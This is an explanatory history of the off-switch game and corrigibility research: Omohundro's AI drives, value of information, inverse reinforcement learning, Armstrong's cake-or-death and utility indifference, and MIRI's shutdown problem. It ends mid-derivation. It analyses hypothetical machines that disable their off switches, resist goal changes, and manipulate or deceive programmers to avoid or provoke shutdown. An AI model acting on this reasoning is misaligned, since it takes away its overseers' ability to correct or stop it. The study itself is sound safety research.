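# The Origins of Uncertainty-Based Deference in Stuart Russell's Provably Beneficial AI Program

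## What is uncertainty-based deference, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Uncertainty-based deference is the idea in AI safety research that a machine might let people correct it or switch it off because it is uncertain about what they want, without a special rule that forces it to. The machine's job is to satisfy human preferences, but it does not know exactly what they are, so a person's decision to stop it gives it useful information. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and three colleagues put the idea into mathematical form in 2016. Russell later built a wider program around it called provably beneficial AI, which aims for designs that can be proven to leave people better off with the machine than without it.

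### Fetching the coffee

Suppose a robot's only task is to fetch coffee, and it can plan ahead and predict what the people around it will do. If somebody presses its off switch while it is on its way to the café, no coffee arrives. A plan that begins by disabling the switch is therefore slightly more likely to succeed than one that leaves it alone. A robot that always picks the plan most likely to succeed will disable the switch, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct.

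Russell (2017) put this in one line in his workshop slides: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." He had told the story at more length in his June 2016 *Scientific American* article, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, in which the robot might even kill people who could interfere with its errand. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) attribute the coffee line to that article, though the article makes the point in other words.

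The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume in February 2008, that machines with many different goals would have reason to resist being turned off. His example, in the talk transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was a robot that plays chess. It can't play any more games once someone turns it off, so it would give very little value to any course of action that ends in shutdown and would act to prevent one. Omohundro thought the same reasoning would lead such a machine to gather resources and protect its goal from being rewritten. A machine that values books, for example, would do very badly by its present goal if an arsonist persuaded it to start burning them. This matters for correction in general, since people who correct a machine often want to change its goal, not just stop it. Bostrom (2012) called the broader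 pattern instrumental convergence, in which sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals pursue similar intermediate ones because those help with almost anything.

Omohundro's argument is informal. He described tendencies that sufficiently advanced systems would have "unless explicitly counteracted". The argument applies to a machine that can foresee its own shutdown, can act to prevent it, and has an objective that shutdown would frustrate. It does not apply to an ordinary chess program, which does not guard its power cord because nothing in the program represents the cord.

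### Two older warnings

Worries about controlling thinking machines are much older than this argument. In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk for BBC radio, Turing (1951) granted that people might keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but said they would still feel humbled as a species. He expected the danger, if it came at all, within the next thousand years. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues opened their paper with this passage and drew from it a question Turing had not asked, which was whether a machine would let people turn it off.

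Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once they have started it, they should make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" matches what they actually want. One of his examples was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt making bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

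Russell has often quoted this warning, but the version in his Scientific American article leaves out Wiener's reason why nobody can interfere. Wiener's reason was that machines act faster than people can follow, so the operator may not realize in time that the machine needs turning off. Omohundro added the problem of a machine that deliberately gets in the operator's way.

### The standard model

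Russell blames the way AI researchers define their goal. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) uses the term "standard model" for building machines that optimize a fixed objective supplied by people. A route planner searches for the lowest-cost path to a destination, and a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, searches for the behavior that earns the most reward. Control theorists and statisticians do much the same when they minimize a cost or a loss.

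This is fine for chess, where the rules define winning. Elsewhere, people rarely manage to write down everything they care about. In his Scientific American article, Russell describes a domestic robot that cooks the cat for dinner because it doesn't understand that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives the more realistic example of social media algorithms whose objective is clicks. Russell argues that these algorithms learn to change their users so that their clicks are easier to predict. He suggests, more tentatively, that this may be adding to political polarization.

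An error in the objective does more harm as the machine gets better at pursuing it. As Russell put it on one of his slides, "The better the AI, the worse the outcome!" If the objective is wrong, people need to be able to stop the machine, but a capable machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent them from doing so. Uncertainty-based deference was meant to solve this problem.

### Some terms from decision theory

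The solution relies on a few standard ideas about choosing under uncertainty. An example that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published in 1931 illustrates most of them. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) discusses the example, in which a photographer is deciding whether to travel to a country town on Sunday. He can take his pictures only if the weather is fine.

Hosiasson gave no figures, so let us say the trip is worth 100 to him in fine weather and −50 in rain, and staying at home is worth 0. These numbers are **utilities**, which measure how desirable each outcome is to the person choosing. If he thinks fine weather has a probability of 0.6, the **expected utility** of going is the average of the two utilities, weighted by the probability of each outcome, which is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40. This is more than staying at home is worth, so he goes. In economics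 and most of AI, a rational agent always picks the option with the highest expected utility.

The 0.6 is his **prior belief**, the probability he assigns to fine weather before he has any new evidence. Suppose he can hear a forecast that predicts rain on 80 percent of rainy days and 20 percent of fine ones. If it predicts rain, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities) lowers his probability of fine weather to about 0.27, which is his **posterior belief**. The trip now has an expected utility of about −9, so he stays at home.

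The forecast raises his expected utility from 40 to 44. If it predicts fine weather, he goes, which contributes 44. If it predicts rain, he stays at home, which contributes 0, whereas going would contribute −4. The increase of 4 is the **value of information**, which is how much the forecast is worth to him before he hears it. A perfect forecast would be worth 20.

The British mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this value is never negative. An agent that maximizes expected utility does at least as well, on average, by looking at evidence before it chooses, "provided that the cost is negligible". It expects to do strictly better unless the same choice would be best whatever the evidence turned out to be. The proof rests on a simple inequality. Write f(j, k) for the utility of act j when observation k turns up, weighted by how probable that is. Then

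Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

On the left the agent picks the best act for each observation, and on the right it must choose one act for all of them. In the photographer's case the two sides are 44 and 40. Informally, someone who looks first can still do what they had planned to do. Torsell credits versions earlier than Good's to Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and Hosiasson herself.

The photographer makes a single decision. For machines that act repeatedly, researchers use a **Markov decision process**, a model with a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. It also has a **reward function**, which assigns a number to what happens at each step. A coffee robot might get 10 for a delivered cup and −1 for each minute it spends on the way. The robot's task is to find a policy, a rule for what to do in each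 state, that maximizes its expected total reward.

In a Markov decision process, the robot always knows which state it is in. A **partially observable Markov decision process** drops that assumption. The robot gets only clues, such as a light in the café window, so it keeps a belief about the true state and updates it as clues arrive. A detour is sometimes worth taking just to get a better clue.

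Both models can represent a great deal of ignorance about the world, but the reward function is normally given in both. Russell and his colleagues dropped this assumption.

### The proposed answer

Suppose the coffee robot is now rewarded for doing what its owner actually wants, instead of for delivering coffee. She probably wants coffee, but the robot cannot be sure. Perhaps she has a blood test in an hour and should drink only water. As the robot sets off for the café, she reaches for its off switch.

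This robot treats her hand reaching for the switch as evidence about whether its plan is good for her, whereas the original robot treated it as an obstacle. If she has a reasonable idea of what is good for her, she will stop the robot when its plan would make her worse off and leave it alone otherwise. Because the robot's only objective is to make her better off, being stopped in exactly those cases serves that objective. Leaving the switch working lets the robot benefit from what she knows, much as waiting for the forecast lets someone plan around the weather. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind for a simple game between a human and a robot, and they present the reasoning as exactly analogous to the result about free information.

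Uncertainty alone does not make a machine deferential. Suppose the robot gives a 70 percent chance that the coffee is worth 10 to its owner and a 30 percent chance that it is worth −10, for an average of 4. If the robot has no way of finding out more, it will behave exactly like a robot that is certain the coffee is worth 4, and it will disable its switch just as readily. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that, in Markov decision processes generally, an agent that cannot learn more about its reward function can replace its uncertainty with an average and act no differently. Uncertainty starts to matter when the robot can still learn something from its owner's choice. A lightning strike that cut the power would give the robot no information about whether she wanted coffee, so the robot would still have good reason to protect itself against lightning.

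The answer therefore depends on the owner as well as the robot. She has to press the switch for reasons connected with what she wants, and the robot has to interpret the press that way. The answer also assumes that engineers can build a machine whose objective is to satisfy someone else's preferences. The theorem shows what such a machine would do, but not how to build it.

### People and dates

Four Berkeley researchers wrote *The Off-Switch Game*: Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a graduate student; Anca Dragan; Pieter Abbeel, who was also at OpenAI; and Russell. Russell was an unlikely critic of the standard model, since he and Peter Norvig had written the textbook that taught it to many students. The paper cites that textbook for the classical approach and presents its own setting as a generalization. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell leads at Berkeley, partly funded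 the work.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit also based in Berkeley, had introduced corrigibility, the disposition to tolerate or assist correction, as a research problem. They had also tried adjusting a machine's payoffs so that it would be indifferent to being shut down.

The main events up to 2019 were these:

- **2014:** The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines much more intelligent than people.
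- **2015:** Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky presented *Corrigibility*, which set out the shutdown problem formally, at a workshop of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference.
- **June 2016:** Russell's Scientific American article gave the deference argument in words, along with an early version of his three principles for designing beneficial machines.
- **August 2016:** CHAI opened under Russell's direction.
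- **2016:** The four Berkeley authors published *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the general framework in which a human and a robot share a payoff that only the human knows. *The Off-Switch Game* followed later that year, and appeared in the proceedings of a major AI conference in 2017.
- **2019:** Russell published *Human Compatible*, which brought the argument to general readers and restated the principles in terms of human preferences, where the 2016 article had spoken of human values.

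## Who treated preferences as unknown quantities before AI safety took up the idea?

Economists, statisticians and AI researchers had modeled uncertain preferences for decades before *The Off-Switch Game*. Some wanted to explain why people keep their options open, and others to advise patients without interviewing them for hours. Most AI research nonetheless followed the standard model and took the reward function as given, partly out of habit and partly because uncertainty about the reward often makes no difference to what a machine should do, as with the coffee robot that has no way of finding out more.

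### The averaging argument

Suppose a robot can carry out a task for its owner. There is a 50 percent chance that the result is worth +10 to her and a 50 percent chance that it is worth −6, while doing nothing is worth 0. The expected value of acting is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2, so the robot acts, just as it would if it were certain that the result was worth 2.

This also holds for long sequences of actions. Let Rᵢ be the possible reward functions and pᵢ their probabilities. Let h be a complete history of what happens, and P(h | π) the probability that policy π produces that history. Then

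Σᵢ pᵢ Σₕ P(h | π) Rᵢ(h) = Σₕ P(h | π) Σᵢ pᵢ Rᵢ(h).

The left side is the policy's expected reward across all the possibilities, and the right side is its expected reward under a single averaged reward function. They are equal for every policy, so the same policy is best for both.

The argument works because P(h | π) does not depend on i, meaning that the events the robot observes are equally likely whichever reward function is true. Now suppose the robot can ask its owner first and she answers truthfully. It goes ahead if the result is worth +10 and does nothing if it is worth −6, so it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. A robot that is certain the result is worth 2 has no reason to ask, and it gets 2 on average. The history now includes the owner's answer, which depends on which reward function is true, so the two sides of the equation are no longer equal.

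Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the averaging result well known. Researchers in several other fields had already studied agents that can learn about preferences.

### Uncertain tastes in economics

In 1979 the economist David Kreps, building on work by Tjalling Koopmans, published a theorem about people who do not know what they will want later. For example, someone booking a table on Monday for dinner on Friday might choose between a restaurant that serves only fish, one that serves only steak, and one that serves both. She thinks it equally likely that on Friday fish will be worth 10 to her and steak 2, or the other way round. The fish and steak restaurants each have an expected value of 6, but the one that serves both is worth 10 because she can wait until Friday and order what she wants then.

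Kreps worked in the opposite direction, from choices between menus to the tastes behind them. He assumed that a person never prefers a menu to a longer one that contains it. He also assumed that if adding certain dishes to a menu brings her nothing, adding them to a longer version of the menu brings her nothing either. Anyone who meets these conditions behaves as if she valued a menu M by the formula

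V(M) = Σₛ max U(x, s),

where s runs over her possible future tastes and the maximum is over the dishes x on the menu. This has the same form as the larger side of Good's inequality about free information.

In Kreps's model, very different lists of tastes can explain the same choices. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, enriched the set of options and showed that the list is then essentially unique. They also allowed for people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves, as a dieter might by booking a fish restaurant.

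A robot that leaves its off switch working also keeps an option open. Kreps's diner, however, makes the later choice herself, once she knows her mood, while the robot leaves the choice to someone else. The ideas are similar, but the off-switch paper does not cite Kreps, so there is no documented influence.

The diner learns her tastes by waiting until Friday, but Richard Cyert, an economist, and Morris DeGroot, a statistician, studied people who have to try things to find out whether they like them. *Adaptive Utility*, which first appeared in 1975, gives the decision maker a probability distribution over her own utility function, and she updates that distribution with experience (Cyert and DeGroot, 1979). A later chapter, *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describes early exploration as an investment that yields information (Cyert and DeGroot, 1987).

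Houlding's *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (2008) illustrates the theory with a shopper who has often eaten apples but never a banana. Suppose an apple is worth 5 to her, and a banana is equally likely to be worth 8 or 0, for an average of 4. If she will buy only one piece of fruit, she should buy the apple, as the averaging argument implies. If she buys fruit on ten days, apples alone give her 50. Trying a banana on the first day and then sticking with whichever fruit she prefers gives her an average of 4 on the first day and 6.5 (the average of 8 and 5) on each of the other nine, for a total of 62.5. Her uncertainty matters only because she can use what she learns to improve a later choice.

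There is modest evidence that real shoppers do this. Houlding describes a study by Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane of laundry detergent purchases by 3,000 American households. Assuming that buyers try unfamiliar brands partly to learn about them predicted purchases only slightly better than assuming that they always buy what looks best at the moment.

### When another question is worth asking

AI researchers came to the subject through a practical problem. A program that advises patients needs to know how much they value different outcomes, and interviews about this are slow and tiring. One group at Stanford worked on prenatal testing, where a pregnant woman can have one of two tests for chromosomal abnormalities, or neither. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage, and the one available earlier is more accurate but riskier. The group's model included possible consequences for later pregnancies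 and had 108 outcomes, of which interviewers could cover about ten an hour. Clinicians often used one standard utility function for everybody instead, which had led to a recommendation that all women over 35 have a test.

Chajewska and Koller, in *Utilities as Random Variables* (2000), proposed treating a person's utilities as unknown quantities with a probability distribution. The distribution can come from a database of other people's answers, so that the program starts with a reasonable guess about a new patient. In a companion paper, *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) used such a distribution to decide which questions to ask the patient and when to stop.

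Their calculation treats a question like the photographer's forecast. If question q can receive various answers r, its value of information is

VOI(q) = Σᵣ P(r | q) maxₐ E[U(a) | r] − maxₐ E[U(a)].

The program's action is a, and U(a) is the patient's unknown utility for it. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) assigns each question q a cost c(q), which includes the user's time and effort. A question is worth asking if its value of information, VOI(q), exceeds c(q).

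For the robot with the +10 or −6 task, a truthful answer raises the expected value from 2 to 5, so the robot should ask unless the burden on its owner outweighs that gain of 3. If she answers correctly only 70 percent of the time, the gain falls to 0.6. Below 62.5 percent, her answer is worth nothing, because the robot would still expect the task to do more good than harm even after a "no".

Chajewska and colleagues tested their method on utility functions that an earlier study had collected from 51 pregnant women. They estimated the distribution of these functions from four fifths of the data and tested the program on the rest. The program stopped asking questions once the expected loss from its recommendation fell below a set threshold. With the looser of two thresholds, it needed 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age, and the average loss was at most 0.04 on a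 scale where a woman's best outcome counts as 1 and her worst as 0. With the stricter threshold, it needed 5.9 to 9.0 questions, and the average loss was at most 0.015. The sample was too small to estimate how a woman's utilities for different outcomes were related, so the researchers had to assume they were unrelated.

The program considered only one question at a time, so it could miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose a late coffee is worth +10 to someone unless she is sensitive to caffeine and also has to get up early, in which case it is worth −8. Each condition has an independent 50 percent chance. If the program learns that one condition is true, the coffee is still worth 1 on average, so the answer doesn't change the decision. Each question is worth nothing by itself, but asking both is worth 2 on average because it lets the program avoid the bad case.

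Boutilier treated the whole interview as a partially observable Markov decision process. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which never changes. The program can either ask a question, whose answer gives it a clue about that function, or make a final decision, which ends the process. A policy takes into account the later questions that an answer might lead to. Boutilier had to approximate the solution because there are infinitely many possible utility functions.

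All of these methods average utilities across possibilities, which only makes sense if the utilities share a scale. Doubling every utility in the robot's second hypothesis would leave the preferences it describes unchanged, but it would change −6 to −12 and the average from 2 to −1, so the robot would do nothing. Boutilier acknowledges in a footnote that some calibration is necessary. According to Houlding, Boutilier later showed how to set a common scale when the best and worst outcomes are the same under every hypothesis. Houlding's thesis does not require that condition.

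The off-switch paper does not cite this work on elicitation either, but Russell knew the field. Ronald Parr had written his doctoral thesis under him at Berkeley, and in a 2015 essay for the website Edge, Russell called inverse reinforcement learning "the sequential form of preference elicitation".

### Learning goals from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a person's reward function from her behavior. Control engineers had studied a similar problem in the 1960s. Rudolf Kalman asked which measures of performance would make a given rule for controlling a machine optimal, and he answered the question for certain simple systems. Other engineers applied the same reasoning to people operating manual controls.

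Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), a three-page conference abstract, posed the problem for reinforcement learning. The aim was partly scientific. Biologists who model a foraging bee, for instance, usually have to assume what the bee is maximizing, and Russell proposed inferring it from the bee's behavior instead.

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), worked out which reward functions would make a given policy optimal. Write Q(s, a) for the total reward from taking action a in state s and following the observed policy π from then on. The policy is optimal exactly when

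Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and action a.

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies this condition for any behavior, because both sides are then zero. If a reward function fits, so does any positive multiple of it. Behavior can also fit different motives. Someone who walks to the same café every morning might want coffee, exercise or a chat with the barista, and an observer who sees only those walks cannot tell which.

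Ng and Russell suggested removing this ambiguity by choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives one answer but discards information about how uncertain that answer is. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) later showed, for a model in which the agent's choices are partly random, that an observer can recover the reward function by watching the agent in sufficiently different environments. The café owner, for example, might learn a lot from a day when the coffee machine is broken.

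In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir kept the uncertainty about the reward function. They started with a prior distribution over reward functions and updated it after each observed action, assuming that better actions are more likely but mistakes are possible. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(αQ), where Q is the action's value under the reward function in question and α measures how reliably the person chooses well. The noisily rational human in the off-switch paper follows the same kind of rule.

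This gives the machine a distribution over what someone wants, but it does not by itself make the machine deferential. Ramachandran and Amir also proved that a machine trying to act well under that distribution should follow the best policy for the average reward function. The averaging argument therefore applies again once the machine stops observing.

Russell's own earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning is the best documented source of the off-switch game. The general framework behind the game, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is named after that work.

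### Machines as assistants

In the models so far, a machine first learns and then acts. An assistant has to do both at once, and it may have to decide whether to interrupt. In 1999, Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, described an assistant called LookOut, which read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted help, or do nothing. Horvitz compared the expected utility of these options at each probability. The program did nothing when the probability was low, asked when it was moderate, and acted when it was high. He also recommended giving users an easy way to dismiss such a program, but this was a rule for designers and not a result of the program's own calculation.

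Alan Fern and colleagues studied assistance over many steps in a 2007 conference paper and a longer 2014 article. In their **hidden-goal Markov decision process**, a person pursues a goal that the assistant cannot see. The assistant watches what she does, updates its beliefs about the goal and chooses actions that reduce her effort. They tested the approach in two game-like environments and in a tool for finding folders on a computer, and it substantially reduced users' work in all three.

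Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite the 2014 article and say that their model uses this type of cooperative objective. The main difference, they write, is that they treat the human as a player in a game and examine how the results change with her policy.

### A human who plays and a machine that can refuse

Fern and colleagues assume that a person's behavior is a fixed function of her goal. But a person who knows that a machine is watching may act differently, for example by exaggerating a movement to make her intention clear. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a simple setting where this can matter, in which a human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes and only the human knows which. How much the robot can learn from a block she places depends on where she would have put it if she had wanted the other shape, and therefore on her whole strategy.

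In 1967 and 1968 John Harsanyi showed how to analyze games in which players do not know one another's payoffs. Each player has a private **type**, drawn at random from a known distribution, and the other players reason about what each type would do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this term for the human's utility for the robot's proposed action. They do not cite Harsanyi, but by 2016 the term was standard in game theory.

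The earlier models of assistance and elicitation also gave the machine no way to stop a person from intervening. A patient could ignore the Stanford program's advice, and a LookOut user could close the window. Fern and colleagues studied a special case in which the person accepts the assistant's action if it helps and can easily ignore it otherwise. Because the assistant could not take that freedom away, researchers did not need to ask whether it would have a reason to. That question arises in the off-switch game because the robot can disable its off switch.

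This changes the calculation, because the robot can ignore her answer to a question but not her decision to press a switch. Suppose the owner of the robot with the +10 or −6 task judges correctly only 60 percent of the time. If she merely answers a question, the robot loses nothing by listening, since it can go ahead whatever she says and still expect 2. If her decision is final, she allows the task with probability 0.6 when the result would be good and 0.4 when it would be bad. The expected value is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 6 = 1.8, so the robot would do slightly better by disabling the switch.

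## What had AI safety writers proposed about uncertain goals and shutdown by 2015?

By 2015, a small group of AI safety writers had studied both ingredients of the off-switch game, but mostly separately. Some had proposed machines that are uncertain about their own goals and learn them from people. Others had looked for a design that would let people switch a machine off. Most of them worked at MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute) or at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The 2015 paper "Corrigibility" considered the two ideas together and expressed doubt that uncertainty about goals would solve the shutdown problem.

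### Goals as hypotheses

Yudkowsky came close to uncertainty-based deference fifteen years before the off-switch game. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes a machine that is certain of its three goals and stops its programmers from deleting the third. It does so because, judged by its present goals, a future self that pursues all three is better than one that pursues only two. Omohundro later gave the same reason.

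His remedy was to treat the goals in the machine's code as hypotheses about something outside the machine, which he called Friendliness. The term meant roughly the behavior that people would recognize as good for them. The programmers know something about Friendliness, so whatever they type is evidence about it.

Yudkowsky illustrated this by counting possible worlds. Out of 100,000 worlds, a plan is Friendly in 90,000 and unFriendly in 10,000. The programmers would condemn the plan in 9,000 of the worlds where it is unFriendly, but in only 9 of the worlds where it is Friendly. If they do condemn it, the machine's probability that the plan is unFriendly rises from 10 percent to 99.9 percent. The increase is so large because, in the machine's model, the programmers would almost never condemn a Friendly plan.

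A machine that is uncertain about its goals has a reason to let people change them. In Yudkowsky's words, letting them do so "derives desirability from uncertainty in the supergoal content", where a supergoal is a goal the machine pursues for its own sake. The machine also has a reason to ask questions. If it would choose correctly 90 percent of the time after asking and 50 percent otherwise, it should ask, and it should avoid anything that would stop it from hearing the answer.

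Yudkowsky had put most of the later argument into words, but he did not turn it into a theorem about when a machine does better by deferring than by acting on its own judgment. He hoped for a machine that would eventually do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong, so he did not intend the deference to be permanent. He also saw that if a machine has an independent reason to distrust its programmers, they cannot talk it out of that distrust, since untrustworthy programmers would also claim to be trustworthy.

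He warned that probabilities alone would not make a machine safe. If some signal adjusts the probabilities, the machine may end up pursuing the signal. In one imagined dialogue, a programmer objects to the machine's actions, and the machine concludes that its real goal must be the programmer's satisfaction with its goals. It then offers to rewire his brain to maximize that satisfaction.

### What people would want

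Three years later, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed what the machine should aim for in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but Yudkowsky says that his **volition** is box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts.

Coherent extrapolated volition applies this to everybody. It is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we want to be, insofar as different people's wishes would then agree. Yudkowsky meant it as a starting point that could be replaced if humanity's extrapolated wishes were for something else.

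Under the proposal, when the extrapolation gives no clear answer, a young machine leaves the problem open and either calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down. If people's extrapolated wish is that no such machine should run, it replaces itself or shuts down in an orderly way. Yudkowsky also considered appointing a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no, but he was unsure whether this would be necessary.

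But the machine ultimately defers to what people would want under better conditions, which may differ from what they tell it to do. Yudkowsky gave a person's present decision some weight but allowed predictable later regret to outweigh it. So the machine might not let someone press the off switch if it predicted that they would later regret it.

### A formula for learning what to value

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed agents called value learners. Dewey's complaint about reinforcement learning was that it produces agents whose goal is to maximize reward, and people's goals are different. A value learner instead has a pool of candidate utility functions and treats the right one as unknown. In slightly simplified notation, it chooses the action a that maximizes

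Σₕ P(h | e, a) Σᵤ P(U | h) U(h),

where e is everything that has happened so far, h is a possible complete history and U runs over the candidate utility functions. The blog post *Value learners & wireheading* explains the rule in words. The agent looks through every possible future and weights each one by how likely the action makes it. It scores that future with the mixture of utility functions that would be appropriate if it came about.

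The averaging argument does not apply because the term P(U | h) lets the agent benefit from learning. If a history includes the owner saying she wants tea, the agent scores that history mostly with utility functions that favor tea.

However, the formula doesn't include a person. The designers have to supply P(U | h), which determines what counts as evidence about the goal. A person reaching for the off switch changes the agent's beliefs about its goal only if the designers have made that count as evidence. Dewey's value learner could therefore defer to people or ignore them completely, depending on how the designers specify P(U | h).

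Bostrom discussed value learning in *Superintelligence*, where he imagined a machine whose goal is to realize the values described in a sealed envelope. The machine's goal stays the same while its beliefs about the envelope's contents change. The machine therefore has a reason to investigate what people want, but this is weaker than a reason to obey an order to stop.

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), written at MIRI, set out what a solution to the value learning problem would require. A machine that works out what its makers intended will not necessarily pursue it, just as people understand that evolution made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, yet use contraceptives. A machine can also draw the wrong lesson from examples. If designers label scenes of happy people as good, it may conclude that it should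 build simple mechanical figures that imitate happiness.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted a system that notices when its examples leave a question open and asks its operators about it. They called Ng and Russell's inverse reinforcement learning a good start on modeling those operators, so MIRI was drawing on Russell's earlier work before he published the off-switch game. But they did not think learning values would make a machine accept every correction. If its learning framework were flawed, the machine would still have a reason to prevent people from changing that framework.

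### Cake or death

A machine that learns its values from people may try to influence what they teach it. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, illustrated this with an example based on a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent thinks it equally likely that it ought to bake cakes or cause deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death counts for 1 under the corresponding utility function. Before acting, it can ask its programmers which it ought to do.

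If it does not ask, it causes three deaths, because 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 is more than the 0.5 it would get from a cake. If it asks, it will do whatever the answer favors. Suppose the designers have made the agent judge its future actions by its present, evenly divided values. Asking is then worth

0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1.

This is less than 1.5, so the agent avoids asking. Armstrong called this the naive version of the problem. The agent should instead score each future with the values it would hold by then. That makes asking worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

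Fixing this mistake is not enough. Suppose the agent has worked out that its programmers will say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, which will then be worth 1. If it does not ask, its values remain evenly divided and three deaths are still worth 1.5, so it causes the deaths without asking. If it could instead bake three cakes but cause only one death, it would ask, even if it had to give up some utility to get the answer it wanted. Armstrong suggested that a capable agent might use leading questions, or wait until the people answering were tired.

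The agent goes wrong because it already knows what the answer will be but does not let this affect its values. For this agent, hearing "cake" makes cake the right goal, whereas from ordinary evidence it would learn something that was already true. Armstrong's solution was a condition he called **conservation of expected ethics**. Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to assign to each utility function later must equal the probability it assigns now. An agent that is sure it will hear "cake" must therefore favor cake already.

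This condition still leaves a loophole. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and will learn which is easier to make before it acts. It expects to make three of the easier thing, with a 0.5 chance that this is the right goal, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that the right goal is whichever is harder to achieve, its expected value falls to 1. The agent would therefore prefer not to hear this, even though the information leaves cake and death equally probable. Armstrong therefore required the condition to hold given any fact the agent might learn. He did not know how to build an agent that satisfied this requirement, and wondered whether it was too strong to be useful.

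The off-switch game would avoid this problem by fixing the human's preferences before the robot moves, so the robot can learn about them but not change them.

### Making a machine indifferent

Armstrong had proposed a different approach to shutdown in a short technical report in 2010. *Utility indifference*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, credits this report with the first proposal for solving the shutdown problem. Armstrong recalled in 2015 that people had suggested making an AI believe that nobody would ever press its off button. He thought it was risky to give a very intelligent machine false beliefs, so he proposed changing its values instead.

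In Armstrong's design, the button sends a shutdown signal along a wire, and a random event either lets the signal through or, very rarely, blocks it. The designers adjust the machine's utility function so that the machine values both outcomes equally. The machine still predicts that the signal will almost certainly get through, but it gains nothing by blocking the signal. It also has no reason to protect the wire, and may dismantle the wire if it needs the metal. Armstrong therefore thought indifference would have to be combined with other safety measures.

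### The conditions for corrigibility

In MIRI's *New paper*, a post from October 2014, the institute released the corrigibility paper three months before its authors presented it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, said that a corrigible agent must meet at least four conditions:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
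2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least tells the programmers about them.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, including when it modifies itself or creates new systems.

These go well beyond leaving an off switch alone. A robot could let its owner press the switch but lie to her beforehand so that she won't want to.

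The paper then focuses on a smaller problem. An agent takes an action, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent takes a second action. It has two utility functions. U_N describes its normal work and may contain mistakes, while U_S rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them so that the agent shuts down when the programmers press the button, but has no incentive to prevent or cause the press. Any new agents it builds must also shut down when the button is pressed, and in all other respects it should maximize U_N.

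The obvious way to combine the two functions, using U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does, gives the agent a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose normal work is worth 10, shutting down is worth 3, and there is a 50 percent chance of a press. The agent's expected value is 6.5. If it gave up 1 unit of value from normal work to deceive the programmers and this reduced the chance of a press to 10 percent, its expected value would rise to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 3 = 8.4, so it would deceive them. If shutting down were worth 20 instead, the agent would want someone to press the button and might do something alarming to make that happen.

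Soares and colleagues tried to remove both incentives with a version of Armstrong's indifference. When somebody presses the button, the agent receives U_S plus a compensating term that depends on its first action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a].

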